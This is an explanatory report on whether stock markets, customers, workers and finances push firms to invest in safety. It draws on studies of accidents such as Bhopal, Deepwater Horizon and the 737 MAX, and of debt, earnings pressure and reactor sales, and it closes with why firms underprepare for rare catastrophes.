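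Cherkasova and Zakharova also summarise earlier work. One review of more than 100 environmental events found a temporary fall that averaged about 2 percent, but the median was only 0.6 percent, so a few large falls raise the average. Carpentier and Suret followed 161 accidents that reached the front page of the New York Times over 50 years. Most of the average fall came from airlines and from cases in which the government intervened, and the loss after environmental accidents lasted less than a year.

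The size of the bill relative to the company seems to explain many of these differences. The table uses van Gulijk and Ale's rough estimates, and the figure for Union Carbide's shares comes from *Contagion Effects in the Chemical Industry Following the Bhopal Disaster* (Kalra, Henderson and Raines, 1995).

| Accident | Estimated cost | Cost as a share of the company's value | What happened to the shares |
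|---|---|---|---|
| Texas City refinery, 2005 (BP) | $3.1 billion | 2–3% | Fell from $63 to $59 |
| Piper Alpha oil platform, 1988 (Occidental) | $1.3 billion | 4–5% | No significant fall |
| Bhopal, 1984 (Union Carbide) | $1.3 billion | 14% | Down 26% after 20 trading days |
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 (BP) | $40–60 billion | 40–50% | Fell from $60 to $24 |

Piper Alpha killed 167 people, more than any other offshore oil accident, and Occidental's shareholders lost almost nothing. Van Gulijk and Ale suggest that a large company's shares react strongly only when the damage exceeds about 15 percent of its value. Their four accidents are too few to establish a threshold, but the pattern suggests that investors respond to the financial damage rather than the deaths. In 44 potash mine accidents studied by Kowalewski and Spiewanowski, also cited by Cherkasova and Zakharova, shares fell more after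 natural events such as floods than after other accidents, which is hard to explain if investors were punishing carelessness.

### Why rivals' shares move too

An accident at one firm can raise its rivals' share prices, because customers may switch to them. It can also lower those prices, because investors may expect stricter rules for the whole industry. Economists call this second effect contagion.

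Kalra and colleagues compared the share prices of American chemical companies after the Bhopal gas leak according to whether they used isocyanates, the family of chemicals that includes the leaked gas. Shares reached their low point about ten trading days after the leak, when Union Carbide was down 32 percent, rivals that used isocyanates were down 2.7 percent, and other chemical firms were down 1.7 percent. Both groups of rivals had recovered ten trading days later.

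Contagion has been stronger in nuclear power. Van Gulijk and Ale cite research that found the share prices of American owners of nuclear plants fell about 10 percent after Three Mile Island, because investors expected expensive new safety measures. After the Chernobyl accident in the Soviet Union, American electricity companies lost 3 percent, and those with reactors lost about twice that.

Brown and colleagues studied 60 accidents at American chemical companies from 2000 to 2013, along with the companies' closest competitors. When fewer than ten people were killed or injured, competitors' shares rose 0.8 percent over the next 30 trading days. With 10 to 99 casualties they fell 1.2 percent, and with 100 or more they fell 5.1 percent. The last figure comes from only two accidents, so something else that affected the industry in those weeks could have caused the drop.

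When customers switch to a rival after an accident, the careless firm loses more, so it has a stronger reason to prevent accidents. Contagion, in which one firm's accident also hurts its rivals, gives a firm no extra reason to be careful itself, because its own precautions can't prevent a rival's accident. It does give the industry a reason to police its members, as American reactor owners do through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

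### When the victims are not customers

Pollution cases allow a better test of reputational loss, because the fine is often public. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) collected 478 environmental violations from 1980 to 2000 and measured the change in the firms' share prices over the two days around the first press report. They compared these losses with the fines, which they could document for 148 cases, according to *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, a summary of the paper by the asset manager Mirova. Firms with larger penalties lost more value, but the losses were about equal to what the legal penalties cost the firms, so on average there was no detectable reputational loss.

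Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019) repeated the analysis in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* and confirmed the result. In more recent cases, share prices fell less, and there was still no significant reputational loss. The average penalty had risen in dollars but shrunk relative to the firms' value. If investors react mainly to legal penalties, regulators can't rely on the stock market to punish polluters.

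The likely reason is that the victims of pollution are seldom the polluter's customers. Drivers can't tell which refinery made their petrol, and the petrol works the same whether or not the refinery leaks. Van Gulijk and Ale add that demand for oil and chemicals is fairly stable, so companies can absorb enormous damage without losing much income.

### Airline passengers

Passengers have a strong reason to avoid a dangerous airline, since they may die in its next crash. Insurance pays for most of the direct costs of an accident, but an airline can't insure against losing passengers, so any fall in demand should hurt it. *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (Borenstein and Zimmerman, 1988) compared passenger numbers after crashes with the numbers expected without them. It found little or no effect on demand before the United States deregulated its airlines in 1978, and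 only weak signs of one afterwards. The airlines' share prices fell by a statistically significant amount, but the loss was small compared with the total harm of the crash.

Savage, in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, uses a simple model to show when passengers would pay for safety. Suppose two airlines fly the same route and differ only in fares and risk. A passenger picks the safer one if

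θ > (difference in fares) ÷ (difference in the chance of a crash),

where θ is the amount of money that the passenger would consider as bad as being in a crash. If the chance of dying is 1 in 5 million on one airline and 1 in 10 million on the other, the difference is 1 in 10 million. A passenger with a θ of $9 million would therefore pay at most 90 cents more for the safer flight.

If a safer airline carried 100 million passengers a year and saved ten lives, it could charge each passenger 90 cents more. That would raise $90 million, which is what the ten lives are worth at $9 million each. Fully informed passengers would therefore give the airline the right incentive to spend on safety. Savage argues that the market fails because passengers can't tell which airlines are safer. Even experts usually can't distinguish the safety records of similar airlines in the same region, so an airline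 that spent more on safety than its rivals couldn't charge higher fares for it. Airlines seldom mention their rivals' records in advertisements.

Investors seem to care whether an airline was to blame for a crash. Mitchell and Maloney (1989) found that an airline's shares fell after crashes that were its fault but not after other crashes. Scheraga and Ornstein, in *Market forces and airline safety*, found large movements in airline shares after accidents, but attributed them to short-term trading and concluded that these movements gave airlines no direct motive to become safer.

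Chalk (1987), in *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety*, found that aircraft makers also lost value, an average of $21.3 million, after a fatal crash that raised doubts about the aircraft's structure. Regulation and lawsuits did not account for all of the loss, so some of it was probably reputational. But if such a crash killed 100 people, the harm would be about $900 million at the NRC's value of about $9 million per life, and the maker's loss would be well under a tenth of that even after adjusting for inflation.

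### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Boeing's customers are airlines, which know far more about aircraft than passengers do and buy in large numbers. Two crashes of its 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Regulators then grounded the plane, which also stopped Boeing from delivering new ones. The US grounding lasted until November 2020.

In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had misled the US aviation regulator. The settlement consisted of $1.77 billion in compensation for airlines, $500 million for the families of the dead and a $244 million fine. The families also sued Boeing separately.

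Most of this loss came from regulators and the law, not from customers who chose to leave. Airlines that wanted to avoid the MAX had only one other large supplier, Airbus, which had a long waiting list. Changing suppliers also means retraining pilots and mechanics. Airlines placed large orders for the MAX again after regulators cleared it. Boeing's reputational loss would be hard to estimate from its share price because the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet in 2020.

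In an article soon after the crashes, the Cato Institute expected the cost of new safety rules to add to Boeing's losses. It also warned that excessive rules could cause deaths by raising fares and leading some travellers to drive instead, which kills far more Americans. In the year the article cites, 36,560 people died on US roads. The last fatal crash of a US airline at that time had happened a decade earlier and killed 50 people.

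### Extra pay for dangerous work

Workers can demand higher wages for dangerous jobs before any accident happens. Suppose a mine has 1,000 workers, each with an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of dying each year. If they value their lives at $9 million, each will want $900 a year more than in an otherwise similar safe job. The mine then pays $900,000 a year in extra wages, which it would save by removing the danger.

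Higher wages for dangerous work encourage a firm to spend on safety only if its wages fall when its own workplace becomes safer. Workers may know that mining is dangerous without knowing whether their own mine is more dangerous than the next one. If every mine owner has to pay the same premium, an owner who makes a mine safer saves nothing on wages. Viscusi found that workers in risky jobs quit more often than workers in safer ones, which suggests that they learn about some dangers only after they start.

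Rare disasters are the hardest dangers for workers to judge. Suppose an explosion at the imaginary refinery would kill 20 of its workers, a loss of $180 million if each death is valued at $9 million. If wages tracked the true risk, the firm would in effect bear this loss too, and it would spend $4.4 million a year on safety instead of $1.8 million. But workers would have to tell whether the yearly chance of an explosion was 1.7 percent or 1.3 percent, and a low injury rate like Texas City's would not help them do that.

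### Does a lower share price lead to safer operation?

A fall in share price after an accident costs the owners money, but it affects safety only if managers expect it in advance or owners make them change afterwards. Boeing's case suggests that this may not happen. In January 2024, after the company had faced years of losses and intense scrutiny, a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because the bolts that should have held it were missing.

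The clearest test comes from mining. *Mine Safety Disclosure* (SEC, 2011), a rule implementing the mine safety part of the 2010 Dodd-Frank financial reform act, requires companies registered with the US securities regulator to list their mines' safety violations, related penalties and legal actions, and deaths in their regular reports. Companies must also file a separate notice when they receive certain serious orders from mine inspectors. Much of this information was already public, so the rule mainly put it where investors would read it.

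Christensen, Floyd, Liu and Maffett compared mines owned by registered companies with other mines, using a difference-in-differences design. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* reports that citations for safety violations fell by about 11 percent and injuries by 13 percent at the registered companies' mines, relative to the rest. Researchers found a smaller reduction in injuries, 4 to 9 percent, at workplaces chosen for inspection by lottery. However, the mines were not randomly assigned to the two groups. An explosion at a mine owned by Massey Energy, a listed company, killed 29 miners three months before the Dodd-Frank Act became law, and may have frightened other listed companies into being more careful. Employers also report their own injuries and could have hidden some, but that would not explain why inspectors found fewer violations.

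The study also contains rare, though indirect, evidence about safety spending. Woody notes in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, a commentary on the working paper, that labour productivity fell significantly because labour costs rose. We would expect this if miners spent more time on safety and less on digging, so the improvement probably cost the firms money.

Investors seem to have been part of the reason. *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, an early version of the research, found that companies lost an average of 0.39 percent of their value when they disclosed an "imminent danger order". For a company worth $1 billion, that is $3.9 million per order, even without an accident. The loss works like a fine, and it applies to common events that managers can learn to avoid. OSHA's press releases about large fines also made violations more costly,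 but through local workers.

Woody objects that US securities law exists to tell investors what matters to a company's finances, and that using it for social aims stretches it too far. The rule also does not cover mines whose owners are not registered with the securities regulator. It may give registered companies a reason to sell their most dangerous mines to private owners, much as oil companies sell old wells to small operators.

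Investors do not always respond to information about risk. Cherkasova and Zakharova cite Makino's study of 18 accidents at listed Japanese chemical companies, in which share prices did not reflect published information about accident risks and fell only after an accident. Krueger, Sautner and colleagues (2021) found, though, that across many countries, incidents that harmed people or the environment, or that involved poor management, became less likely after governments required companies to report on their environmental and social conduct. But governments may tighten other rules at about the same time, and these incidents include much more than industrial accidents.

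Investors seem to have ignored at least one detailed warning about process safety. In January 2007 the Baker panel criticized how BP managed the risk of disasters at its American refineries. According to van Gulijk and Ale, the panel's report had a negligible effect on BP's share price. The panel had not examined offshore drilling, so investors could not have predicted the 2010 Deepwater Horizon blowout from its report, but they had reason to doubt how BP managed its other dangerous operations.

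## Do profits, debt and ownership change what a firm spends?

A firm's finances seem to affect safety even when laws, lawsuits and insurance stay the same. American workplaces have more injuries after their parent companies take on debt, and injury rates are higher at firms that barely meet analysts' profit forecasts. The effect of ownership is harder to predict. Injuries fell after private-equity funds bought listed companies, and reactors seem to have become no more dangerous after utilities sold them to companies that depend on power sales for their income. These studies measure injuries, accidents and shutdowns, but not safety spending directly.

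### Why a shortage of money might matter

In the first section's model, a firm spends another dollar on safety whenever that reduces its expected losses by more than a dollar. This assumes that the firm can always raise the money. A firm with little cash has to borrow, and lenders charge a heavily indebted firm more or refuse to lend to it, partly because earlier lenders may have first claim on whatever the new money earns.

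Suppose cash is so scarce that each dollar is worth $1.50 to the firm in another use, such as paying off an expensive loan. The firm then stops spending on safety once another dollar saves less than $1.50, just as if the loss L were a third smaller. If the imaginary refinery had to bear the whole $2 billion of harm, it would spend $9.8 million a year instead of $13.9 million, and the yearly chance of disaster would rise from 0.5 to 0.75 percent. A firm that stood to lose $1 billion would cut its spending from $6.9 million to $2.9 million.

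Safety spending is also easy to postpone, because a plant that skips a year of training usually looks no different at the end of it. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016), the published version of their study of debt and injuries, Cohn and Wardlaw argue that the benefits of safety spending come slowly and are hard to demonstrate to investors because serious accidents are rare. Safety specialists repeatedly told them that tight budgets were an important obstacle to safety.

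A link between weak finances and accidents could have causes other than a shortage of money. Bad managers may both lose money and neglect safety, and the cost of accidents can itself weaken a firm's finances. A shortage of money could even make a firm safer by forcing it to run its plants more efficiently.

### Airline profits and accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested whether 35 large American passenger airlines had more accidents after less profitable years between 1957 and 1986. Rose measured profitability by operating margin, which is profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue, and used the previous year's figure so that the cost of an accident could not explain any link. The analysis allowed for flight length, each airline's experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and changes that affected all airlines in a given year.

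In Rose's study of airlines, a profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4 percent fewer accidents the next year. For an airline with the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that means a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. If profits had no effect, chance would produce a link this strong about 7 percent of the time. The link became stronger and clearer when Rose compared each airline only with its own record in other years, so lasting differences in management quality between airlines are unlikely to explain it.

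The same rise in margin was associated with roughly 15 to 20 percent fewer accidents among the smallest airlines in the sample, but showed no clear effect among the largest. Rose suggests that the largest airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may watch them more closely. If the second explanation is right, finances matter less where a regulator fixes much of the spending.

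Rose also studied less serious incidents from 1981 to 1986. Each extra percentage point of profit margin was associated with 4 to 8 percent fewer reported incidents at small airlines, but more at the largest airlines. Careful airlines may report more of their incidents, so the accident figures are more trustworthy than the incident figures.

### Debt and injuries

Cohn and Wardlaw matched the injury records of about 25,000 American workplaces from 2002 to 2009 with the accounts of the 2,251 listed companies that owned them. About 7,900 workplaces appeared in more than one year, so the researchers could compare the same workplace across years. When a parent company's debt rose by an amount equal to 22 percent of its assets, injuries rose by 5.6 percent the following year, and injuries that kept someone away from work rose by 6.5 percent. Cohn and Wardlaw call the 5.6 percent rise modest but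 not trivial.

Cohn and Wardlaw found that higher debt came before higher injury rates, not after them, so the cost of injuries probably did not cause the debt. But when each workplace was compared with itself over time, injuries were not linked to how much cash the company held or earned that year. Cohn and Wardlaw do not treat these results as strong evidence that debt causes injuries.

For a better test, the researchers used three events that changed how much cash some companies had for reasons unrelated to safety. They compared workplaces owned by those companies with similar workplaces whose parent companies were affected less or not at all.

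| Event | Affected workplaces | Change in injuries, relative to similar workplaces | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tax holiday in 2004 cut the rate on profits brought home from abroad from 35 to 5.25 percent | Parent had foreign profits | About 2.4% fewer | Less certain when the comparison stays within one industry |
| Credit dried up in 2007 and 2008 | Parent had a lot of debt falling due | About 2.8% more | The two groups had different injury trends beforehand |
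| Oil prices rose and fell between 2002 and 2009 | Parent also produced oil, but the workplace did not | About 2.2% fewer for each doubling of the price | Only 150 workplaces, owned by 19 companies |

Each test has a flaw, but the three events affected largely different companies, and the same flaw would not explain all three results. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that a rise in yearly cash flow equal to about 15 percent of a company's assets would cut injuries by 8.4 to 11.9 percent. The events changed companies' cash by much less than that, so the estimate extrapolates well beyond the observed changes.

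They also found that companies lost roughly $99,000 in market value per injury after their injury rates rose, though they warn that this figure depends on many assumptions. If it is about right, companies short of cash may be skipping precautions that would have paid for themselves.

Evidence on deaths is more limited. Cohn and Wardlaw cite Nie and Zhao's finding that Chinese coal-mining companies with more debt had more deaths. They also cite Dionne and colleagues, who found some evidence that debt affected airline accidents, but only at airlines whose debts exceeded their assets. Such an airline has little left to lose in bankruptcy, so it may neglect safety even when it has the cash to spend on it.

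Lenders can also press for cuts directly. Loan contracts often require the borrower to keep its debts or profits within agreed limits, and if the borrower breaches them, the lender can demand changes. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that safety for ordinary employees gets worse after a breach, and attributes this to pressure to cut costs. Earlier research had mostly found that lenders' supervision improves firms' performance, so the same intervention may help a firm's finances and harm its workers.

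### Just meeting the forecast

Profitable firms can be under pressure too. eBay's share price fell 22 percent after its profit for the last quarter of 2004 was one cent per share below analysts' forecasts, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017). A manager who expects to miss a forecast by a cent can make up the difference by delaying maintenance or giving the same staff more work.

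Caskey and Ozel tested whether companies' efforts to meet earnings forecasts harm workers. They used more than 35,000 yearly OSHA injury reports for 2002 to 2011 from workplaces owned by 868 companies, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the negative consequences of managing to quarterly earnings*. About one worker in 24 was injured at companies that met or just beat the forecast, compared with one in 27 at companies that missed it or beat it comfortably. OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety* reports that injury rates in the first group were still 5 to 15 percent higher after adjusting for other differences. Workloads also rose at the companies that just met their forecasts.

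Companies that just met their forecasts had more injuries than those that missed them, so lack of cash is a poor explanation for this pattern. Pressure to meet forecasts is a better explanation. Some companies may also have been rushing to fill a surge of orders, which could raise both profits and injuries.

Madsen, a researcher at Brigham Young University, found a similar pattern in a later study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines were safest when their profits were much better or much worse than in the recent past. Accidents became 7 percent less likely for every 10 percent by which an airline's performance differed from its profit goal, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*. Rose's method assumed that accidents either rose or fell steadily with profits, so it could not have detected this pattern.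 Madsen doubts that managers consciously cut safety to hit a target.

Analysts may improve safety as well as put pressure on firms. Bradley and colleagues found that injuries rose at firms that lost analysts, that analysts' coverage matters most where unions are weak, and that managers are more likely to discuss safety on calls with investors when more analysts are present. This is compatible with Caskey and Ozel's results if analysts' attention makes firms more careful in most years, but managers are tempted to cut corners to meet analysts' forecasts when earnings are close to them.

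### Private-equity buyouts

Private-equity funds buy whole companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and hope to sell them later at a profit. In *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020) found that injuries fell after buyouts. This suggests that debt is not all that matters, since debt alone should make injuries rise. They studied buyouts of listed American companies from 1997 to 2007 and compared each workplace with up to five others of similar size in the same industry.

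Over the four years after a buyout, injuries fell by 11 to 15 percent relative to the comparison group. For the average workplace in the sample, which had 448 employees, that is three or four fewer injuries a year. The fall began in the second year, which is plausible if new working methods take time to work. The new owners may have recorded injuries less fully, but the chance that a surprise OSHA inspection found a serious violation also fell, by 22 to 29 percent.

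Injuries fell less after buyouts that left the company with more debt, so debt still seemed to matter, but other changes must have outweighed its effect. Executives told Cohn and colleagues that the new owners had focused on the main business and collected more information about operations, sometimes including injuries. Job cuts cannot easily explain the improvement, because they were concentrated at the safer workplaces.

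Leaving the stock market may also have reduced injuries. Injuries fell most at companies that had been followed by many analysts or held by investors who traded often, and there was no such fall after buyouts of companies that were already private. This fits Caskey and Ozel's results, but Cohn and colleagues call the explanation speculative because listed and private companies differ in many other ways. Funds also choose which companies to buy, and may pick those where they see easy improvements.

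### The sale of half of America's reactors

The studies of debt and forecasts left out regulated utilities, which include many owners of nuclear plants. Starting in the late 1990s, many American states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent power producers. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to raise profits.

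The sale of reactors to independent producers changed what a breakdown cost the owner. Regulators usually let a utility charge prices that covered its costs, so when a reactor stopped, customers often paid for the replacement power. An independent producer loses the income from the electricity it would have sold. Suppose a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns $60 for each megawatt-hour and spends $7 of that on fuel. A three-day shutdown costs the independent owner about $3.8 million in lost profit, before any repairs. If better maintenance prevented one such shutdown every two years, the owner would gain about $1.9 million a year.

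The reactors' output did rise. Davis and Wolfram found in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry* (NBER) that operating efficiency rose by 10 percentage points, mainly because the reactors were out of service less. Karney's *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation* (2019) repeated the analysis with more years of data and confirmed the gain.

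Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared safety at the reactors that were sold with safety at those that utilities kept. After the sales, the sold reactors had fewer unplanned power changes caused by faults, fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions by the regulator and lower radiation doses for workers. These events are rare, so the estimates are imprecise. In an earlier version, Hausman (2011) concluded more cautiously that safety had not deteriorated and had in some cases improved.

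Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined one of these measures, unplanned emergency shutdowns, after correcting what they saw as problems in the data and method. The improvement became much smaller and less statistically significant. It could not be distinguished from noise when they used only data from before 2008, or left out 2008 and 2009. Half of the sales had taken place by 2001, so if new management had made reactors safer, several years of improvement should have been visible in the data from before 2008. Hausman (2019) answered the criticisms in a comment in the same journal.

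The claim that the sales made reactors safer is therefore weak, but neither study found that the reactors became more dangerous. That is mildly encouraging, because they were running more of the time. If a reactor runs 90 percent of the time instead of 80 and has the same number of emergency shutdowns a year, it has 11 percent fewer per hour of operation.

*Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019) extended the work on output to reactors around the world and found that the effects of competition on reliability varied widely, with the clearest gains in the United States and Canada. American reactors also outperformed those in rich countries that had opened their markets earlier and more fully, so competition alone cannot explain their record.

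Preventing faults that stop a reactor from selling power improves both profit and safety. Repairing a backup pump that the plant needs only in an emergency improves safety but can reduce profit, since the owner may have to stop the reactor to do it. The owner also gains much less from preventing a disaster than from preventing ordinary shutdowns. Under Price-Anderson, the accident in the earlier example would cost the owner of a single reactor about $5.2 billion. If the chance of that accident is 1 in 100,000 a year, removing the risk is worth $52,000 a year to the owner, compared with $1.9 million for preventing the ordinary shutdowns.

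A regulator can narrow this gap by closing a plant whose backup systems are in poor condition, which turns a remote risk into an immediate loss of sales. Hausman thinks the good results depend heavily on this power, and warns that they might not last if safety rules were loosened, as some of the NRC's 2026 proposals would do. The results may also not apply to a plant about to close, whose owner has few future sales to protect and so less reason to pay for repairs.

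## Do firms prepare too little for rare catastrophes, and why?

Firms probably prepare too little for some rare catastrophes, even when they would have to pay for all the harm and could afford to. Managers almost never experience a disaster, so they get little correction if they underestimate the risk, and they tend to take a record without disasters as proof of safety. Most of the evidence for this comes from laboratory experiments and investigations of single companies. There is also good evidence that some industries spend too much on other risks.

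### What "too little" means

A firm spends too little on safety if another dollar would prevent more than a dollar of harm. This can happen because others bear part of the harm or because the firm owns too little to pay for it. The owner of the imaginary refinery might still spend too little even if it had to pay the whole $2 billion cost of a disaster and had the money. It would base its spending on its managers' estimate of the chance of a disaster, and that estimate may be wrong.

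| Managers' estimate of the chance of disaster | Yearly safety spending | True yearly chance of disaster | Yearly cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the true chance | nothing | 2% | $40.0 million |
| Half the true chance | $6.9 million | 1% | $26.9 million |
| Correct | $13.9 million | 0.5% | $23.9 million |
| Twice the true chance | $20.8 million | 0.25% | $25.8 million |
| Ten times the true chance | $36.9 million | 0.05% | $37.9 million |

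Halving the estimate has the same effect as halving the loss the firm bears. Large errors in either direction cost society about the same.

A disaster doesn't prove that a firm spent too little on safety. If 400 refineries each spent the ideal $13.9 million a year, two of them would still have a disaster in an average year. Investigators could probably find a cheap precaution that would have prevented each one, but the firm would have had no way of knowing beforehand which of many such precautions it would need.

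Outsiders have a few partial ways to judge a plant's risk before an accident. Engineers can model how the plant might fail, though HSE warns that such estimates can be wrong by a factor of ten. Regulators can also look at near misses. In nuclear power, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"*, these are events, such as equipment failures and human errors, that raise the risk of core damage enough for the NRC to send an inspection team. A reactor with many near misses is probably more dangerous than its owner thinks.

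A third test is whether a firm meets its own standards. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel found that BP's system did not ensure that its refineries met the company's internal standards on time. The standards covered equipment inspections, critical alarms, emergency shutdown devices and near-miss investigations. A firm that falls behind its own schedule is probably doing less than its engineers thought necessary.

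### Spending too much on other risks

Some industries pay a great deal to remove small risks. Tengs and colleagues found that controls on toxic substances typically cost far more per year of life saved than injury prevention does. Reactor operators also often spend more to avoid a unit of radiation than the NRC's official price for it. Regulators required much of this spending, so it doesn't show that firms would overspend on their own.

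Rare disasters can also frighten people more than the expected harm justifies. *The day after the disaster* (Liang, Rakow and colleagues, 2022) cites surveys in which people rated nuclear and industrial chemical accidents among the greatest dangers to society. It also cites Gigerenzer's finding that many Americans drove instead of flying after the September 2001 attacks, and that more of them died on the roads than would have died in the air.

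Liang and colleagues pooled seven experiments in which 841 students played a computer game. In each of 400 rounds, a student chose a house in one of three villages, one of which was safe. In the other two, a house had the same 0.9 percent chance of being hit by a disaster in any round. Disasters struck one of these villages about once in 100 rounds and hit 90 percent of the houses, and struck the other about once in ten rounds and hit 9 percent. After their first loss, 52 percent of students left the village with rare, large disasters, and 28 percent left the one with frequent, small ones. A firm whose managers react this way might spend too much just after a catastrophe.

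### Years without feedback

Managers can't learn the true chance of a disaster from their own experience. Suppose each plant in an industry has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster every year.

| Who is watching | Plant-years observed | Chance of seeing at least one disaster |
|---|---|---|
| A manager who stays at one plant for 5 years | 5 | 0.5% |
| An engineer who stays at one plant for 40 years | 40 | 3.9% |
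| A company with 10 plants, over 10 years | 100 | 9.5% |
| An industry with 400 plants, over 5 years | 2,000 | 86% |

The industry has a disaster every two and a half years on average, but almost every manager leaves without seeing one at their own plant.

Judging managers by results can reward the wrong decisions. Suppose a manager saves $1 million a year by cutting inspections, and the cut doubles the annual chance of a disaster to 2 in 1,000. If a disaster would cost the firm $2 billion, the cut adds $2 million a year to its expected losses, twice what it saves. But about 99 percent of managers who make this cut will leave after five years with $5 million in savings and no disaster, and an owner who judges them by results will promote them.

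Liang and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who learned about a risk by making repeated choices acted as though rare losses were less likely than they were. In their own game, students chose between a safe village and risky ones, and the results were similar even though the screen showed the odds throughout. In half of the rounds, the risky villages paid 25 percent less on average than the safe one, yet students chose a risky village 48 percent of the time. Almost a third of the students suffered three or more disasters, so any of them who moved to the safe village after the first must have later returned to a risky one. The bonus was only about $2.50, so the students had little reason to be careful.

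The evidence on firms comes from case studies. The Baker panel found that BP tended to focus on the short term, and that leadership on process safety seemed to have suffered because refinery managers changed jobs so often. It also warned that a long period without an accident can make people complacent, and that "people can forget to be afraid". AIHA's *interpreting near misses*, published by an association of workplace health specialists, explains that this happens because most people have never had a serious accident, so their experience leads them to believe that precautions are unnecessary.

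### Near misses that look like successes

A near miss could supply some of the missing feedback. Suppose a disaster happens only if two safeguards fail together. The first fails in 1 percent of years at a well-kept plant and in 10 percent of years at a neglected one. An inspector who starts out thinking a plant is equally likely to be either should raise the estimated chance of neglect to 91 percent after one failure of the first safeguard. A year with no failure should lower the estimate only from 50 to 48 percent.

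Many people judge a near miss much as they judge a success. In the first experiment in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager similarly after a near miss and after a success, and both ratings differed significantly from those after a failure. In further experiments, people who knew of an earlier near miss chose a riskier option than people who didn't.

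Dillon and Tinsley's analysis suggested that people felt safer after a near miss without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. If so, giving managers more accurate probabilities may not be enough to correct the bias. Dillon and Tinsley also considered whether people felt safer because they had learned something about the safeguards. If nobody knows how reliable the second safeguard is, seeing it work once is evidence in its favour.

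How people interpret a near miss also affects the precautions they take. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied responses to dangers such as hurricanes. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, explains that people take fewer precautions if they see a near miss as a disaster they avoided. Information about how close the event came to causing harm counteracts this effect.

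Liang and colleagues found that near misses made people slightly more careful. When a disaster hit neighbouring houses but spared the student's own, the share of students who moved rose by 8 to 14 percentage points, compared with 45 to 53 points when it hit their own house. Those students could see the damage next door, but a refinery vapour cloud that drifts away without igniting leaves none, so managers are more likely to find it reassuring. BP had eight earlier incidents in the same part of the Texas City unit and still did not fix the problem.

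AIHA calls the research on near misses "unequivocal", which is too strong given Liang's results. Evidence from real emergencies is also mixed. Dillon describes a study by Dow and Cutter of Hurricane Bertha, which prompted evacuations in South Carolina in 1996 but struck North Carolina. The needless evacuation played only a minor part in people's decisions about whether to leave when Hurricane Fran threatened them later that year.

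Nearly all of this evidence comes from experiments on individuals, although Dillon and Tinsley's results are more relevant to engineering firms because they studied NASA staff. There are some statistics on companies, and the McDonough School of Business reports that airlines learned from near misses only in categories they already recognised as risky. In a later article, Tinsley says that poor leadership, as well as more basic psychology, is sometimes to blame when organisations fail to learn from near misses.

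### Risks that seem too small to consider

The economist Howard Kunreuther argued that many people ignore a risk once its probability seems to fall below some threshold, however bad the outcome would be. In *Disaster Insurance Protection* (1978), Kunreuther and colleagues surveyed American homeowners in areas prone to floods or earthquakes. Many had no insurance, even though the government subsidised flood cover. *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) also cites earlier research in which people who saw a risk as low were unlikely to protect themselves against it.

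Threshold thinking differs from an ordinary underestimate because it depends on how a manager divides up the risk. Suppose a plant could explode in 50 different ways, each with a yearly chance of 1 in 50,000. A manager who ignores anything less likely than 1 in 10,000 would ignore all 50, though together they give the plant a 1-in-1,000 chance of exploding each year. If an explosion would cost the firm $2 billion, each one adds $40,000 a year to its expected losses, so a repair that removed one of them for $10,000 a year would be worth making.

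Kunreuther suggested describing risks over longer periods to get people to notice them. A plant with a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster each year has about a 2.5 percent chance of one over 25 years, and a company with 20 such plants has a 39 percent chance of at least one disaster in that time.

This evidence comes from surveys and experiments on households. Some homeowners didn't know they could buy flood insurance or what it cost, so a threshold is only one possible explanation. Large firms employ specialists to analyse unlikely accidents, and regulators often require them to, so thresholds should matter less to them. Still, the Baker panel found that BP's refineries did not adequately identify and analyse their hazards, and that this problem was systemic. The panel did not test whether managers were ignoring risks below a threshold.

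### Drift under cost pressure

A firm can become dangerous through a series of small changes without anyone deciding to take a large risk. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen described how in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). Managers and workers have to avoid losing too much money, overloading the staff and having an accident. They notice quickly when costs or workloads are too high, but may not notice that they are close to an accident until it happens. Each effort to save money or work can therefore move the plant a little closer to disaster.

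If the refinery cuts its $13.9 million safety budget by 10 percent every year, then after seven cuts it spends $6.6 million a year, and the yearly chance of disaster has doubled from 0.5 to 1 percent. No single cut raises that chance by more than about 0.1 percentage points. The refinery has a 94 percent chance of getting through all seven years without a disaster, which would make each cut seem harmless.

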